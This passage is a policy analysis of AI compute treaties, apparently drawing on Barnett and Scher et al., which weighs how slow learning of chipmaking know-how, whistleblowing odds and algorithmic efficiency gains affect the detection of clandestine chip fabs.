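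Making chips in secret would become more attractive if a treaty blocked the easier ways of getting them. Barnett thinks that tracking new chips from the factory would be considerably easier than finding those that companies have already sold, so a treaty would probably start with good control over new production but with many existing chips unaccounted for. As those chips gradually broke down or became outdated, a cheat who needed replacements would have to steal newly made chips or make their own.

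### What a delay is worth to inspectors

The delay caused by missing know-how helps monitoring partly because a secret becomes harder to keep over time. Suppose a clandestine fab has 100 staff, each with a 0.5% chance per year of telling the authorities. The fab would have a 61% chance of staying secret for one year but only an 8% chance of staying secret for five. If it needed five years of learning before it could make useful chips, it would usually be exposed first.

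This result depends heavily on how willing people are to talk. If each person had only a 0.05% chance of talking each year, as might be true of a loyal or frightened workforce, the plant would have a 78% chance of staying secret for five years. Whistleblower protection and slow learning therefore strengthen each other. A delay helps monitoring much less in a country where nobody dares to report anything. Such a country may also be able to shorten the delay by assigning experienced engineers to the project.

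Progress in AI can offset the delay by reducing the number of chips a project needs by the time a secret fab can make them. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability by about a factor of three each year, and Barnett gives estimates ranging from three to sixty. Suppose a dangerous project needs 10,000 accelerators today, and a clandestine fab needs five years to learn to make them. At a factor of three per year, the project would need only about 41 accelerators by the time the fab was ready. At the yield assumed above, that is 17 wafers instead of more than 4,000.

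If limits on research slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 per year, the project would still need about 1,300 accelerators, or roughly 550 wafers. So a treaty that restricts research into more efficient AI, as Barnett and Scher et al. both propose, would also preserve much of the protection that comes from slow learning. Without such restrictions, a newcomer who made no progress in fabrication for five years would still get closer to having enough chips, because it would need fewer.

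However, a cheat who needed only 41 accelerators would have little reason to build a fab, because stealing or hoarding that many would be much easier. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would allow anyone to keep up to 16 H100-equivalents together without monitoring. A hidden fab is a serious threat only if dangerous AI needs few enough chips for a small plant to make, but too many for a cheat to acquire in other ways. That combination might never occur, or might not last long.

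Secret fabrication is most likely late in a long agreement, when the hidden stock of old chips has worn out and inspectors have good control over new ones. By then, a newcomer who started early would have had years to learn. Missing know-how would therefore protect most in the first few years, when smuggled and hoarded chips are the bigger danger, and less later, when a hidden fab might be the best remaining way to get chips.

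Inspectors also can't measure know-how. They could find out that an EUV machine had gone missing, but not that a group of engineers had worked out why their transistors kept failing. An agreement meant to last for decades would need to track chipmaking equipment from the start, including some used machines for older nodes if AI ever became efficient enough to run on simple chips. The years a newcomer spent learning would then give inspectors extra time to find the plant, and the agreement could still work if AI assistants cut those years to months.
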